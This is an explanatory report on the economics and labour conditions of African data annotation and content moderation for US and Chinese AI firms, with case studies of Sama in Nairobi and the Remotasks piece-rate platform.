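# Who benefits from African contributions to AI training data: large US and Chinese technology firms or African communities

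## What Africans contribute to AI, and what it means to benefit more

Companies train AI systems on large collections of examples, such as photographs, recordings, sentences and ranked answers. Africans contribute to these collections in three main ways. Many work on data that comes from elsewhere. Their jobs include data annotation (labelling, transcribing, ranking or correcting data so that an AI system can learn from it) and content moderation (reviewing users' posts against a platform's rules), and moderators' decisions can also serve as training labels. Others supply data about themselves, such as recordings of their speech, photographs of their faces and scans of their irises. A third group does research. These linguists and computer scientists, many of them volunteers, assemble and publish datasets in African languages, often under an open licence, which lets anyone reuse them.

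Contributors receive different returns. An annotator earns a wage or a piece rate, which is a payment per finished task however long it takes. Someone who records speech or sits for a photograph may get a single payment or nothing. A researcher who publishes under an open licence has usually given up the right to charge. Firms in the United States and China own most of the AI systems built with these contributions. People disagree about whether those firms or African communities gain more, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they use "benefit" to mean different things.

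### From a desk in Nairobi to a product on sale worldwide

A video clip from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses can be followed from recording to AI training. A wearer who has agreed to share data for AI training records a short video. Until the spring of 2026, some of these clips went to annotators in Nairobi who worked for Sama, an outsourcing firm (a company that employs workers to do annotation or moderation for a client). Sama is now liquidating (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). An annotator watched the clip and marked what was in it, with tasks that included drawing boxes around objects, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users' intimate moments*. Meta then used the labels to teach its AI to interpret footage from the glasses, for example to tell a kitchen from a bedroom. Meta sold more than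 seven million pairs in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*.

Outsiders know about this chain because annotators told two Swedish newspapers in February 2026 that the clips showed people undressing and having sex. Their accounts first prompted the allegations behind a US lawsuit over Meta's privacy promises (Fortune, 2026). Meta ended the contract within two months, and 1,108 workers got six days' notice. The Next Web also reported that the same workers had said the job paid better than most alternatives open to them.

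Anwar and Graham's *Digital labour at economic margins* describes the middle of such a chain in more detail, though its fieldwork is older, from 2014 to 2019. They visited a foreign-owned centre in a rural African town, a ten-hour drive from the nearest international airport, where three hundred people worked in three eight-hour shifts. A sales team in San Francisco won orders from technology firms. For makers of driverless cars, the workers outlined and labelled everything in photographs of American streets, down to the wires and the leaves. A supervisor checked each image before returning it to the client. An image took between one and five hours, and the target was seven a shift, so workers could meet it only if their images took little more than an hour each on average. Pay was about $300 a month, "a decent salary for the region". A worker who met the target on 22 shifts a month would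 have earned just under $2 an image.

It is much harder to find out what the client paid for that image and how much it added to the value of a car. Anwar and Graham had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that kept them from naming the firm or the town. The workers knew even less. When asked what the pictures were for, one answered, "They don't tell me; they just want lots of tagged images."

### The usual route

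In 2025 the African Content Moderators Union and PersonalData.IO, a Swiss non-profit, pooled what former moderators knew about their employers, checked it against company websites and published the result as an interactive map, *DATA4MODS*. They found 78 outsourcing centres in 39 of Africa's 54 countries, with the most (eight) in Nigeria. According to the account that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre carried, the work goes from these countries to subcontractors and then to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung, and most of the subcontractors are in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe, with four in Africa. Hugo, a typical case, has its headquarters in Michigan, contracts with Meta and Google, and runs centres in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya.

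Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) later revised their map for an academic paper, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, which put the spread at 43 of 55 countries and identified 17 firms. Six of the firms have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, and one each in the Middle East and South-east Asia. So Africans own part of the middle of the chain, even if foreign firms own nearly all of the end. Some clients are African too. Realm Digital, one of the 17 firms, works for Standard Bank and Vodacom, both South African. But Pidoux and colleagues had client information for only seven firms and knew mostly about East and West Africa. Katsha (2025), in *Big Tech Companies Are Hiding Their Outsourced African Workforce*, likewise noted that the map may miss some African clients. The map also doesn't show volumes or sums of money, so a country with one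 small office counts the same as Kenya.

In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Margarida Silva of the Dutch research organisation SOMO used public sources to identify at least 30 intermediaries that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, 20 of them headquartered in the United States. Intermediaries tend to depend more on their clients than the reverse, because a single client can account for between 14 and 48 per cent of an intermediary's revenue, while each large client spreads its work over many intermediaries. When Google dropped the annotation company Appen in 2024, Appen lost about 30 per cent of its revenue. Chinese-owned platforms have also used intermediaries. One of the union's founders moderated TikTok posts in Kenya as an employee of Majorel, an outsourcing firm now owned by Teleperformance of Paris.

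### Three tests of benefit

Someone who asks whether Africans benefit from all this may have any of three comparisons in mind.

The *counterfactual test* compares what contributors have with what they would have had otherwise, such as what a worker would have earned without the annotation job. The *division test* measures how much of the total gain from a deal each side keeps. The *control test* is based on who owns the labels, recordings and finished model, who decides how they are used, and who can end the arrangement, rather than on income.

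A hypothetical example shows how much these can differ. Wanjiru earns $200 a month from a market stall. An outsourcing firm offers her $300 a month to label images, and she closes the stall. The firm charges its client $700 a month for her work and spends another $300 on the office and supervisors. Her labels raise the client's earnings by $1,900 a month.

| | Receives each month | Pays or gives up | Gain |
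|---|---|---|---|
| Wanjiru | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| Outsourcing firm | $700 | $600 | $100 |
| Client | $1,900 | $700 | $1,200 |

The deal leaves Wanjiru better off by half her old income, so it passes the counterfactual test. She keeps about 7 per cent of the $1,400 total gain and the client keeps 86 per cent, so the deal fails the division test under any standard that requires a nearly equal split. It also fails the control test, because her contract assigns every label to the client, who can stop ordering at any time. Raising her wage to $900 at the client's expense would give her half the gain, but she would still own none of the labels. A community can also have control without income, as when a village keeps full rights over its recordings but never finds a buyer.

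Even this benefit could easily disappear. Suppose the job ends after four months and Wanjiru then needs two months without income to regain her place at the market. Two monthly losses of $200 would cancel her four monthly gains of $100. If the work had also harmed her sleep or her health, she would have been better off staying at the stall. The comparison has to include the months after the job ends, so short contracts and sudden terminations matter here as much as hourly pay.

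Each test needs different evidence, and people often offer the wrong kind. Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 data workers, nearly all in Kenya, and found that 72 per cent of those who answered on pay earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. This gives some indication of how the job ranks, but not of what these people would have earned without it, and 67 of the 81 had no job when surveyed. The work itself may have caused some of that unemployment, since several of the union's spokespeople say the industry has blacklisted them.

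Applying the division test requires the clients' financial records, which no outsider has. Silva notes that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 even to disclose which annotation services they use. Even with better data, people would disagree about what share is fair. Some would split the gain equally, some would pay a Kenyan what an American gets for the same task, and some consider any deal fair if both sides agreed to it. Wanjiru's deal passes the test under that last view.

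Contracts and licences are evidence of who has control. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes how former moderators in Kenya and Nigeria used European data protection law to obtain their own employment records. Teleperformance's terms let managers change a worker's duties at their discretion and promised bonuses for hitting targets that the records did not specify. Outsourcing firms also have limited freedom, because clients set how long each project lasts, what it requires and how it runs. Only four workers recovered such records, so the terms may not be typical, but they come from the employers' own files rather than from memory.

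### Two positions

The best-known version of the data colonialism thesis comes from *The Costs of Connection* (2019), by the sociologist Nick Couldry and the communication scholar Ulises Mejias. They argue that firms continue the colonial pattern of extraction by turning human life into data and treating it as a resource free for the taking, as colonial powers treated land, labour and raw materials. They apply this to people everywhere, including in rich countries. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, made the case for Africa in particular. Salami (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development*, presents her as arguing that Africans take in Western technology with "little regulation or critical scrutiny" and come to depend on Western infrastructure while local products are neglected. Salami adds that data often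 leaves the continent and generates profits elsewhere.

Some annotators talk in the same way. At a meeting of Kenya's Data Labelers Association in early 2026, a speaker named Angela compared today's technology companies with the Imperial British East Africa Company and said, "We are just products, part of their operation" (Koebler, 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'*). People who hold this view object to who ends up with the power, so a wage does not resolve their complaint. They are applying the control test, and to some extent the division test.

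Those on the other side see voluntary trade, and their arguments address the counterfactual test. Scale AI, the American company behind the piece-rate platform Remotasks, told Silva that contributors are "independent contractors who choose when and how much they work" and that it has safeguards to keep earnings at or above local minimum wages. Samasource, now called Sama, said that its workers' incomes rose fourfold after four years, a claim that Vota (2026) set out to examine in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*. Such a rise doesn't establish a counterfactual gain, since some of those workers would have found better jobs anyway. Kenya's government promotes outsourcing as a remedy for youth unemployment. Supporters also argue that if a firm trains a system on Hausa or Swahili speech, millions of people may be able to talk to their phones in those languages, whoever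 owns the model.

Both sides can therefore be right about the same deal. Anwar and Graham took roughly this view in Social Europe, writing that the digital economy offers jobs to African workers "but even more of an opportunity" to the corporations that profit from their labour. The real disagreement is over how scarcity of work affects consent. Okolo and Tano (2024), in *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market*, point out that many African economies cannot provide full employment, which makes data work "an enticing opportunity". A worker with worse alternatives gains more by accepting the work but can demand less for it, so high unemployment makes the deal look better on the counterfactual test and worse on the division test. Okolo and Tano want labour standards, unions and better pay rather than an end to the work. The workers who drew the map want much the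 same, and Pidoux and colleagues stress that these workers object to the conditions, not to the work itself.

### Who the "African communities" are

"African communities" covers at least four groups. *Workers* want pay, security and recognition of their skills. *Speakers* of a language want tools that work in it. Most of them will never belong to a data community, the far smaller group of people who create a dataset in that language. *Institutions* such as universities, research networks and African-owned outsourcing firms want funding, credit and custody of what they build. *States* want jobs, tax revenue and a say over data that leaves the country.

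These interests conflict. Kenya's government tries to attract outsourcing firms, while the African Content Moderators Union has been unable to register formally there and cannot get independent funding without registration. An African owner of an outsourcing firm may be as reluctant as an American one to raise wages, since higher wages reduce the firm's margin unless the client agrees to pay more. A university that releases speech recordings under an open licence may gain citations for its researchers and better software for speakers, but the people recorded can then no longer charge the companies that use the recordings.

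States have moved furthest on control, at least on paper. In *Data policies in Africa*, Ferracane and González Ugarte count 46 African economies that restrict cross-border data transfers, either by requiring local processing or by attaching conditions, up from none at the start of this century. Enforcement is weaker, and Salami found only 26 countries with a data protection authority. These restrictions also don't bring anyone money by themselves. They give officials more bargaining power with foreign firms, but they can also block a sale that the people in the dataset would have welcomed.

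## Sama in Nairobi: annotation for OpenAI and Meta

Outsiders know more about Sama than about most annotation employers in Africa. A journalist obtained records of its contracts with OpenAI, economists ran a randomised trial of its jobs, researchers from Oxford interviewed its staff, and former workers sued it. Sama also claimed for years that AI work lifts Africans out of poverty, so its record is a good case for the counterfactual test.

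### Impact sourcing

Leila Janah, an American entrepreneur, founded Sama in 2008 as a non-profit called Samasource. She thought a steady job at a living wage would do more for very poor people than expensive aid programmes, and that technology companies had plenty of simple digital tasks to outsource. She and the Rockefeller Foundation helped develop impact sourcing, in which an outsourcing firm deliberately hires people who have little chance of regular employment, so that ordinary commercial contracts reduce poverty.

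Impact sourcing appealed to clients because, as *The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) explains, impact-sourcing firms could cheaply do the short, irregular jobs that conventional outsourcing firms found unattractive. Outsourcing clients surveyed by Accenture ranked cost and quality above social goals. Sama therefore had to pay enough to reduce poverty while charging a competitive price. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Janah defended its pay levels by arguing that much higher wages would distort the local labour market.

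Sama later became a for-profit company and raised $14.8 million and then $70 million from investors. By its own count, it had affected the lives of about 65,000 people by early 2023. Of these, 15,083 had worked for Sama. Most of the others were workers' dependents, and about 9,000 had only taken a short course in digital skills.

Sama's records suggest that it hired poor people in Nairobi. Before joining, 70 per cent of its recruits there had lived on less than $1.90 a day, and 76 per cent had been unemployed or underemployed. But in Gulu, a city in northern Uganda, managers had come to prefer graduates because they learned the tasks faster. Almost everyone Muldoon and colleagues interviewed there had a bachelor's degree.

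### Three contracts with OpenAI

OpenAI hired Sama in late 2021 to help make its language models less offensive. GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, often produced violent, sexist or racist text because it had learned from hundreds of billions of words taken from the internet. OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a second AI system to recognise such text. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reconstructs the project from hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

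Beginning in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama in Nairobi. Around three dozen workers, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, read and labelled them. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. OpenAI built the resulting detector into ChatGPT and also used the work to help remove toxic material from training data.

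The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, and OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 per hour of work. Perrigo and Sama gave different figures for what the workers took home.

| Worker | Take-home pay per hour | Share of the $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller, minimum (Perrigo) | $1.32 | 11% |
| Labeller who exceeds every target (Perrigo) | $1.44 | 12% |
| Quality analyst who meets every target (Perrigo) | $2.00 | 16% |
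| Lowest-paid worker (Sama) | $1.46 | 12% |
| Highest-paid worker (Sama) | $3.74 | 30% |

Labellers, who made up most of the three teams, thus took home 11 or 12 cents of each dollar OpenAI paid. Sama's spokesperson said the $12.50 covered all costs, including infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of the project's quality analysts and team leaders. The spokesperson gave no amounts and would not say which jobs paid $3.74.

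Those extra salaries probably account for little of the gap. If OpenAI paid only for the labellers' hours, and ten labellers on $1.44 an hour shared two analysts on $2 and one team leader on $3.74, the whole team would take home $22.14 an hour while OpenAI paid $125. The workers' share would be 18 per cent. The remaining $103 would have to cover income tax, benefits, counselling, offices, computers, managers in San Francisco and any profit. Without Sama's accounts, nobody can tell how much of that was profit.

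The sums were tiny for OpenAI. Sama cancelled the contracts early, which reduced their final value to about $150,000, according to OpenAI. At $12.50 an hour, that covers 12,000 hours of work, for which the workers would have taken home between $16,000 and $24,000 in total. OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion when Perrigo's article appeared in January 2023. It is impossible to say how much of that valuation depended on the detector, though Perrigo judged the work vital, since a chatbot that kept insulting people would have been hard to sell.

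Labellers took home slightly less than the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour at the time (Kenya has no universal minimum wage). This comparison understates Sama's pay a little, because a minimum wage is normally a pre-tax figure and Perrigo's figures are after tax. Sama paid labellers a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus roughly $70 because of the explicit material.

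All four workers said the material had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene of sexual abuse. They said the counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful, and that pressure to keep up output left little time to attend them. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time for individual and group sessions. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure.

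In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, some of them illegal under US law. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or 56 cents each. Within weeks it cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months earlier than planned. Sama said that OpenAI had asked for illegal categories only after the pilot had begun. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Four employees recalled their managers instead attributing the cancellation to a TIME article published that February about Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

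Most of the labellers moved to projects without the $70 supplement, and others lost their jobs. One of them recalled telling the managers that the work "was a way to provide for our families". Few other jobs were available, so their wish to stay does not show whether the work was good for them.

### What a job at Sama added to earnings

Economists have estimated how workers would have fared without Sama's jobs, which is unknown for nearly every other employer in this industry. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, randomly assigned applicants to three groups. One took Sama's introductory course in digital work, another took the course and received a referral for a job at Sama, and the control group received neither. Because assignment was random, the control group's later earnings are a fair estimate of what the other applicants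 would have earned without Sama's help. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit, carried out the trial on the ground. According to its *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, the sample was 1,115 young people on low incomes, and the study ran from 2016 to 2020.

J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* reports that the course and referral together raised earnings by 37 per cent and reduced unemployment. (J-PAL is a research network that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes.) The rise in earnings is large for someone near the poverty line, and it is the strongest evidence from Sama that Africans can benefit from this work.

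It is also far below Sama's own claim that its workers' earnings rise on average to 3.6 times their previous level when they join. Both figures can be true. For example, a woman might have earned $50 a month before joining Sama and $180 there, 3.6 times as much. If she would by now have been earning $131 elsewhere, Sama has added $49 a month, or 37 per cent, and the other $81 of her rise would have come without it.

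Even so, 37 per cent probably understates the value of an actual job. Muldoon and colleagues describe the trial as measuring the effect of training and a job, but the researchers assigned only referrals, which did not guarantee a job. People who were referred but never worked at Sama still count in the average and lower it. If half the group got Sama jobs only because of the referral, and it made no difference to the rest, the gain for that half would be 37 divided by 0.5, or 74 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the 260 per cent increase that Sama claims would require that only one in seven got a job through the referral.

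The trial measured earnings and ended in 2020, before Sama began labelling text for OpenAI, so it does not show whether later workers gained enough to make up for distress or exhaustion. Sama was a partner in the study, but the researchers were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and randomisation leaves a company little room to skew the results in its favour.

The results for these applicants are also hard to extend to Nairobi as a whole. Senior managers told Muldoon and colleagues that as many as 40,000 people might have applications in at once. With that many applicants, a referral may mostly determine who gets the job, and the person hired can take a place that would have gone to someone else. The city's gain depends on how many jobs foreign clients pay for, which the trial did not measure.

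### Inside the delivery centres

Muldoon and colleagues visited two Sama centres in Nairobi and one in Gulu in April and May 2023. They were working for Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that scores employers on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation. Sama had invited them and arranged most of the 46 interviews. To check what they heard, they also talked to current and former workers they had found independently, and did not tell Sama who those workers were.

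They found that some basic pay was below the living wage Sama promised, meaning enough for a worker and family to live decently. Sama's own staff had calculated this at 27,469 shillings ($201) a month in Kenya in 2022. One annotator showed a payslip with a basic salary of 23,805 shillings, 13 per cent less. Another reported 28,000, slightly above the living wage, but a third said that newcomers started on 20,000, 27 per cent below it. In Uganda, everyone they spoke to on the lowest pay scale fell short of the local living wage.

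A senior manager replied that Sama treated the living wage as a benchmark, and that all its workers reached it once bonuses and benefits were included. The company also blamed high inflation. Sama's marketing, however, presented the living wage as a minimum. Another senior employee said the gap was no surprise, since the company liked to use the flexibility in the calculation to pay a little less.

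One manager estimated that Sama's wages were 10 to 15 per cent above the market rate for outsourcing firms, and people who had worked at other firms ranked Sama among the better ones. Some of its workers had paid off debts, bought small assets or gone back to studying, while others were taking out high-interest loans to get through the month.

Muldoon and colleagues were more critical of job security. Managers said most employees might have one-year contracts, but most of the workers interviewed had contracts for one or three months, and some for a week. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench" without pay, sometimes for months. About 1,000 people could be on the bench at once. A worker on $200 a month who spends four months of the year there averages $133 a month, less than the basic salary of a newcomer in steady work.

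Fear of the bench also helped managers get unpaid overtime. Employees who missed their daily target might have to stay another hour, and those who fell behind over the week might work five or six hours on Saturday. Several women said managers had let pregnant workers' contracts lapse to avoid paying for parental leave. Workers at two centres said male managers had demanded sex in return for jobs.

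Muldoon and colleagues conclude that Sama transferred a large amount of value from annotators to senior managers and investors. They cite an estimate that directors in North America earned over $300,000 a year, 125 times an annotator's salary. This inequality is striking, but it is weak evidence of how the client's money was divided, because a handful of large salaries may be a small part of the costs of a firm with thousands of employees. A full account would require Sama's margins, which they do not give.

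After the researchers presented their findings, Sama raised basic pay to the living wage before bonuses, made twelve-month contracts standard, stopped monitoring screens, and took steps against unpaid overtime and sexual harassment. Its Fairwork score rose from 0 out of 10 in August 2023 to 5 in December, and some of the workers confirmed the improvements. Better conditions were therefore possible despite price competition. Sama may have had more room than its rivals to make these changes, though, because its backers included a development fund and a pension fund that were willing to accept lower returns.

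### The moderators' lawsuits

Sama did both content moderation and annotation for Meta, and the best-known lawsuits are about the moderation. At Meta's first content review centre in sub-Saharan Africa, Sama's employees watched Facebook videos of executions, rape and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would not renew its $3.9 million moderation contract, and some 200 people lost their jobs. Sama stopped moderating content that March but continued to label data for Meta.

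By then Daniel Motaung, a South African who had worked there as a moderator, was already suing both companies. According to Nothias, he alleges human trafficking and unreasonable working conditions, including irregular pay, poor mental health support and the breaking of a union. His lawyers base the trafficking claim on recruitment. They say that misleading advertisements did not warn applicants what the job involved, and that people came from other African countries on false pretences. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing".

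Forty-three other moderators brought a second case in March 2023, after Sama announced its withdrawal, though ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* gives their number as 185. They say that Sama dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel, the next contractor, avoided hiring anyone from Sama on Meta's instructions. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta answered that Kenya's labour court had no jurisdiction over a foreign company and that it had never employed the moderators. A judge ruled in April 2023 that the court could hear the case, and the Court of Appeal agreed in September 2024 that Meta could be sued in Kenya. Neither ruling established that Meta owed the moderators anything.

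In another suit, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is 120 million shillings per moderator. The total, about $28 million, is seven times the value of the moderation contract that Sama gave up. If courts awarded anything close to that, compensation for the injuries would exceed what Meta had paid for the work.

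Nothias listed three lawsuits against Meta still in progress in Kenya in March 2026. Distill Intelligence's news digest, *Latest Sama News & Updates*, reports that the labour court has also ruled in favour of 187 former moderators in a case against Meta and Sama. Such a ruling can decide a procedural point and leave compensation for later. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group that works on technology in Africa, was still demanding compensation in November 2026.

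Moderators made these allegations about moderation, so the allegations are not findings about annotators. Annotators complained to the Oxford researchers mainly about short contracts, unpaid hours and low pay. However, OpenAI's labellers, who were annotators, spent their shifts reading descriptions of the same kinds of abuse that moderators watched.

### The smart-glasses contract

In February 2026, the Swedish press published Sama annotators' accounts of footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, and the dispute that followed ended Sama's business with Meta. The Kenya-based journalist Naipanoi Lepapa reported the story with *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten*, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Sama gave notice of the 1,108 redundancies on 16 April.

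Meta and Sama gave different reasons for the break. Meta said it had stopped working with Sama "because they don't meet our standards", in a statement quoted by the website The Slop. HapaKenya (2026) reported that Sama attributed the loss to changes in its client's programmes. Sama also said it had tried and failed to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

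The timing suggests that the newspaper reports influenced Meta's decision, but not how. Meta may have punished a contractor whose workers had embarrassed it. It may equally have decided that it could not trust a contractor with customers' videos once the contractor's staff had described them to journalists, which would fit the remark about standards. Only the contract or the two companies' correspondence could show which. In either case, annotators had exposed a privacy problem in Meta's product, and over a thousand people at Sama lost their jobs afterwards. They had no say in the decision, so the arrangement failed the control test.

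Sama said it would offer counselling and help with the transition, and would continue annotating data and evaluating AI models, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. It issued the notices under Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which entitles a redundant worker to at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. Someone earning $200 a month would receive about $300 in severance after three completed years.

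Seven months later Sama was liquidating and blamed the lawsuits, Perrigo reported on 9 November. Losing a contract on which it had employed more than a thousand people is at least as plausible a cause, and Sama has a reason to emphasise its opponents' role.

The closure also matters for the claim that these jobs lead to better ones. Vota notes that Samasource had wanted workers to move on within two years. By 2023, managers told Muldoon and colleagues that people often stayed for more than five years and that the company had had little success placing them in better-paid jobs elsewhere. The company had not surveyed its former employees for some time. Some annotators thought they had learned useful office and communication skills, while others said labelling data had prepared them only for more labelling. If the second group is right, people who spent years at Sama are now looking for work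 with little more to offer employers than when they joined.

### Who should answer for outsourced workers

The moderators' claims have depended on whether a client can be liable for people its contractor employs. Kenya's politicians, as well as its courts, have taken up this question. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that after Motaung and others sued, Sama took its problem to the president. In December 2024 President William Ruto told a public meeting in Nairobi that the law had changed and that nobody would take the company to court again. But the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which would make outsourcing firms rather than their clients responsible for workers' claims, was still before the Senate. Its status in late 2026 is unclear, but it had not stopped the suits against Meta by March, when Nothias reviewed them.

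Supporters of such a law care most about employment, and Fairwork (2025) notes that Kenya gives priority to the growth of outsourcing firms. A client that fears lawsuits in Nairobi can send its images to another country. Muldoon and colleagues, who are critical of the industry, agree that small differences in cost can move a contract across the world. A rule that protected Kenyan annotators might therefore cause some of them to lose their jobs.

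The likelihood of that depends on what better conditions would cost. If OpenAI had paid enough extra to double a labeller's take-home pay from $1.32 to $2.64 an hour, its rate would have risen from $12.50 to $13.82, or 11 per cent before any additional tax, and its $150,000 bill would have grown by about $16,000. OpenAI could easily have afforded this, but a rival outsourcing firm that kept wages down could still have offered a lower price. Liability for psychological injury is a more serious deterrent, because the damages that moderators seek are several times larger than the contracts.

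Those damages are also the main reason to keep clients liable. If workers can sue only the outsourcing firm, former Sama employees have to claim against a company in liquidation and may win a judgment that it cannot pay. A client could also avoid paying for harm to workers by choosing contractors with few assets. Ngugi reports a similar complaint from the Oversight Lab, that workers end up pursuing the contractor while the company that benefits stays out of reach.

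Muldoon and colleagues suggest regulating clients in their home countries. Germany's Supply Chain Act, which took effect in January 2023, required companies to look for human rights risks among their suppliers and allowed fines of up to 8 million euros. Such a law applies wherever the client sends the work, so it gives the client no reason to leave Kenya. But Kenyan workers would depend on a foreign regulator to enforce it, and most clients in this industry are American.

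The Oversight Lab wants Kenya to investigate the companies and regulate outsourcing more tightly. Its opponents have good access to the government. Atieno and colleagues found at least 12 publicly documented dealings between the Kenyan state and global technology companies since 2023, many on undisclosed terms. When Kenya proposed capping ride-hailing companies' commissions, the companies weakened the proposal, but drivers organised and limited the damage, according to SOMO's *Kenya*. Annotators are much less visible to the public than drivers, so they may find it harder to do the same.

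## Piece-rate annotation: Remotasks, Mindrift and Chinese firms in Kenya

Sama's salaried annotators had an employer they could take to court, but many other annotators in Africa sign up on a website and work at home for a piece rate. The platform classes them as independent contractors, so nobody owes them steady work, notice or severance pay. Their income depends on how the platform hands out tasks and which finished tasks it agrees to pay for.

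### From sign-up to payout

Dzieza (2023) joined Remotasks and interviewed more than two dozen annotators around the world for *AI Is a Lot of Work*. Scale AI, whose customers include OpenAI and the US military, owns Remotasks, but neither Remotasks' website nor Scale AI's mentioned the other company. A Kenyan whom Dzieza calls Joe trained hundreds of people for Remotasks in Nairobi without knowing who owned it.

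Joe's boot camps took in 50 recruits every two weeks, and over half usually dropped out. Ephantus Kanyugi, who trained people for several platforms, told the journalists Arends and Cleary that Kenya had more than 100 trainers, each of whom had to recruit 100 people a week. That would be half a million recruits a year, so the pace can't have lasted long unless many people took more than one course. Kanyugi said that most recruits earned nothing for their first month's work and that perhaps 10% stayed.

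Those who stay must take an unpaid course and pass a test before each new kind of task. Dzieza tried a project labelling clothes in photographs, which came with 43 pages of instructions. Dresses pictured in a magazine counted as dresses, and a shirt reflected in a mirror counted as a shirt. Clients want annotators to follow the same rules because a model learns badly from examples if some annotators label reflections and others skip them. An annotator who guesses wrong can lose access to the project and have to start again on a different one.

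Tasks then arrive in a queue, which is sometimes empty. Training a large model takes a huge number of labels at first and far fewer later, so a project may last for weeks or run out after a dozen tasks. Victor, who joined while he was a student in Nairobi, woke about every three hours at night to check for work. He once stayed up for 36 hours labelling elbows, knees and heads in pictures of crowds.

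A task pays from a few cents to several dollars. Former Scale employees told Dzieza that the price varies with how many annotators are available and how quickly the client needs the data. Remotasks promised payment only "per accepted task", according to NTV Kenya's *Remotasks users in Kenya unable to access online gig site*. Kanyugi told Arets, in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, that he could lose the whole payment for hours of work if he labelled one image badly or took too long.

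An Egyptian annotator interviewed for *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) said that the platform Clickworker held earnings for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and that transfers from PayPal to a bank card happened only at the start of a month. A large share of the workers in that study had earned less than $10 in three months.

A platform can also reject work or close an account at any time. Fairwork (2025) surveyed 776 workers on 16 online platforms and found that 31 per cent had at some point gone unpaid and 40 per cent knew of no way to appeal.

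### What one task pays per hour

Kanyugi told Arets that he earned $10 to $20 an hour when he joined Remotasks in 2020. As more people signed up, the rates fell until he was working three hours for $2, or 67 cents an hour.

That figure leaves out the time he spent looking for tasks and taking tests. The trade news site Outsource Accelerator reports that 752 workers in an earlier Fairwork survey spent 26.8 per cent of their time on such unpaid activities. If Kanyugi was typical, three hours of labelling took about 4.1 hours in all. Nobody has published a rejection rate for Remotasks, so the last line of the table assumes the company rejected one batch in ten.

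| What the calculation counts | Hours | Average payment | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the task only | 3.0 | $2.00 | $0.67 |
| Also searching, waiting and tests | 4.1 | $2.00 | $0.49 |
| Also one batch in ten rejected | 4.1 | $1.80 | $0.44 |

This rate is worse than average. The Kenyans Dzieza interviewed earned $1 to $3 an hour on Remotasks at the start of 2023. If those figures covered only time on tasks, the same two deductions would reduce them to between $0.66 and $1.98. The legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52. On that basis, the better-paid annotators earned somewhat more than the minimum and many earned less than half of it.

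Kanyugi's previous job is a rough guide to what he would have earned without Remotasks. In the Nairobi office of CloudFactory, another annotation firm, he earned about $180 a month and spent $80 of it on travel. Remotasks was clearly better at first, since he could make the remaining $100 in ten hours at $10 an hour. By the time he was making 44 cents an hour, he was working 16 hours a day. Eight-hour days, 26 days a month, would have brought in about $92 at that rate, slightly less than he had left after travel at CloudFactory.

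### Remotasks leaves Kenya

Remotasks had been popular with young Kenyans who were unemployed or in low-paid jobs, according to *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024). *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (Wanga, 2024) reports that in March 2024 the company emailed its Kenyan workers that it was "discontinuing operations in your current location" from the 8th. The company gave no reason but promised to pay for completed work. People who tried to log in were blocked. The company also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan that month, according to Gold, who cites the technology news site Rest of World.

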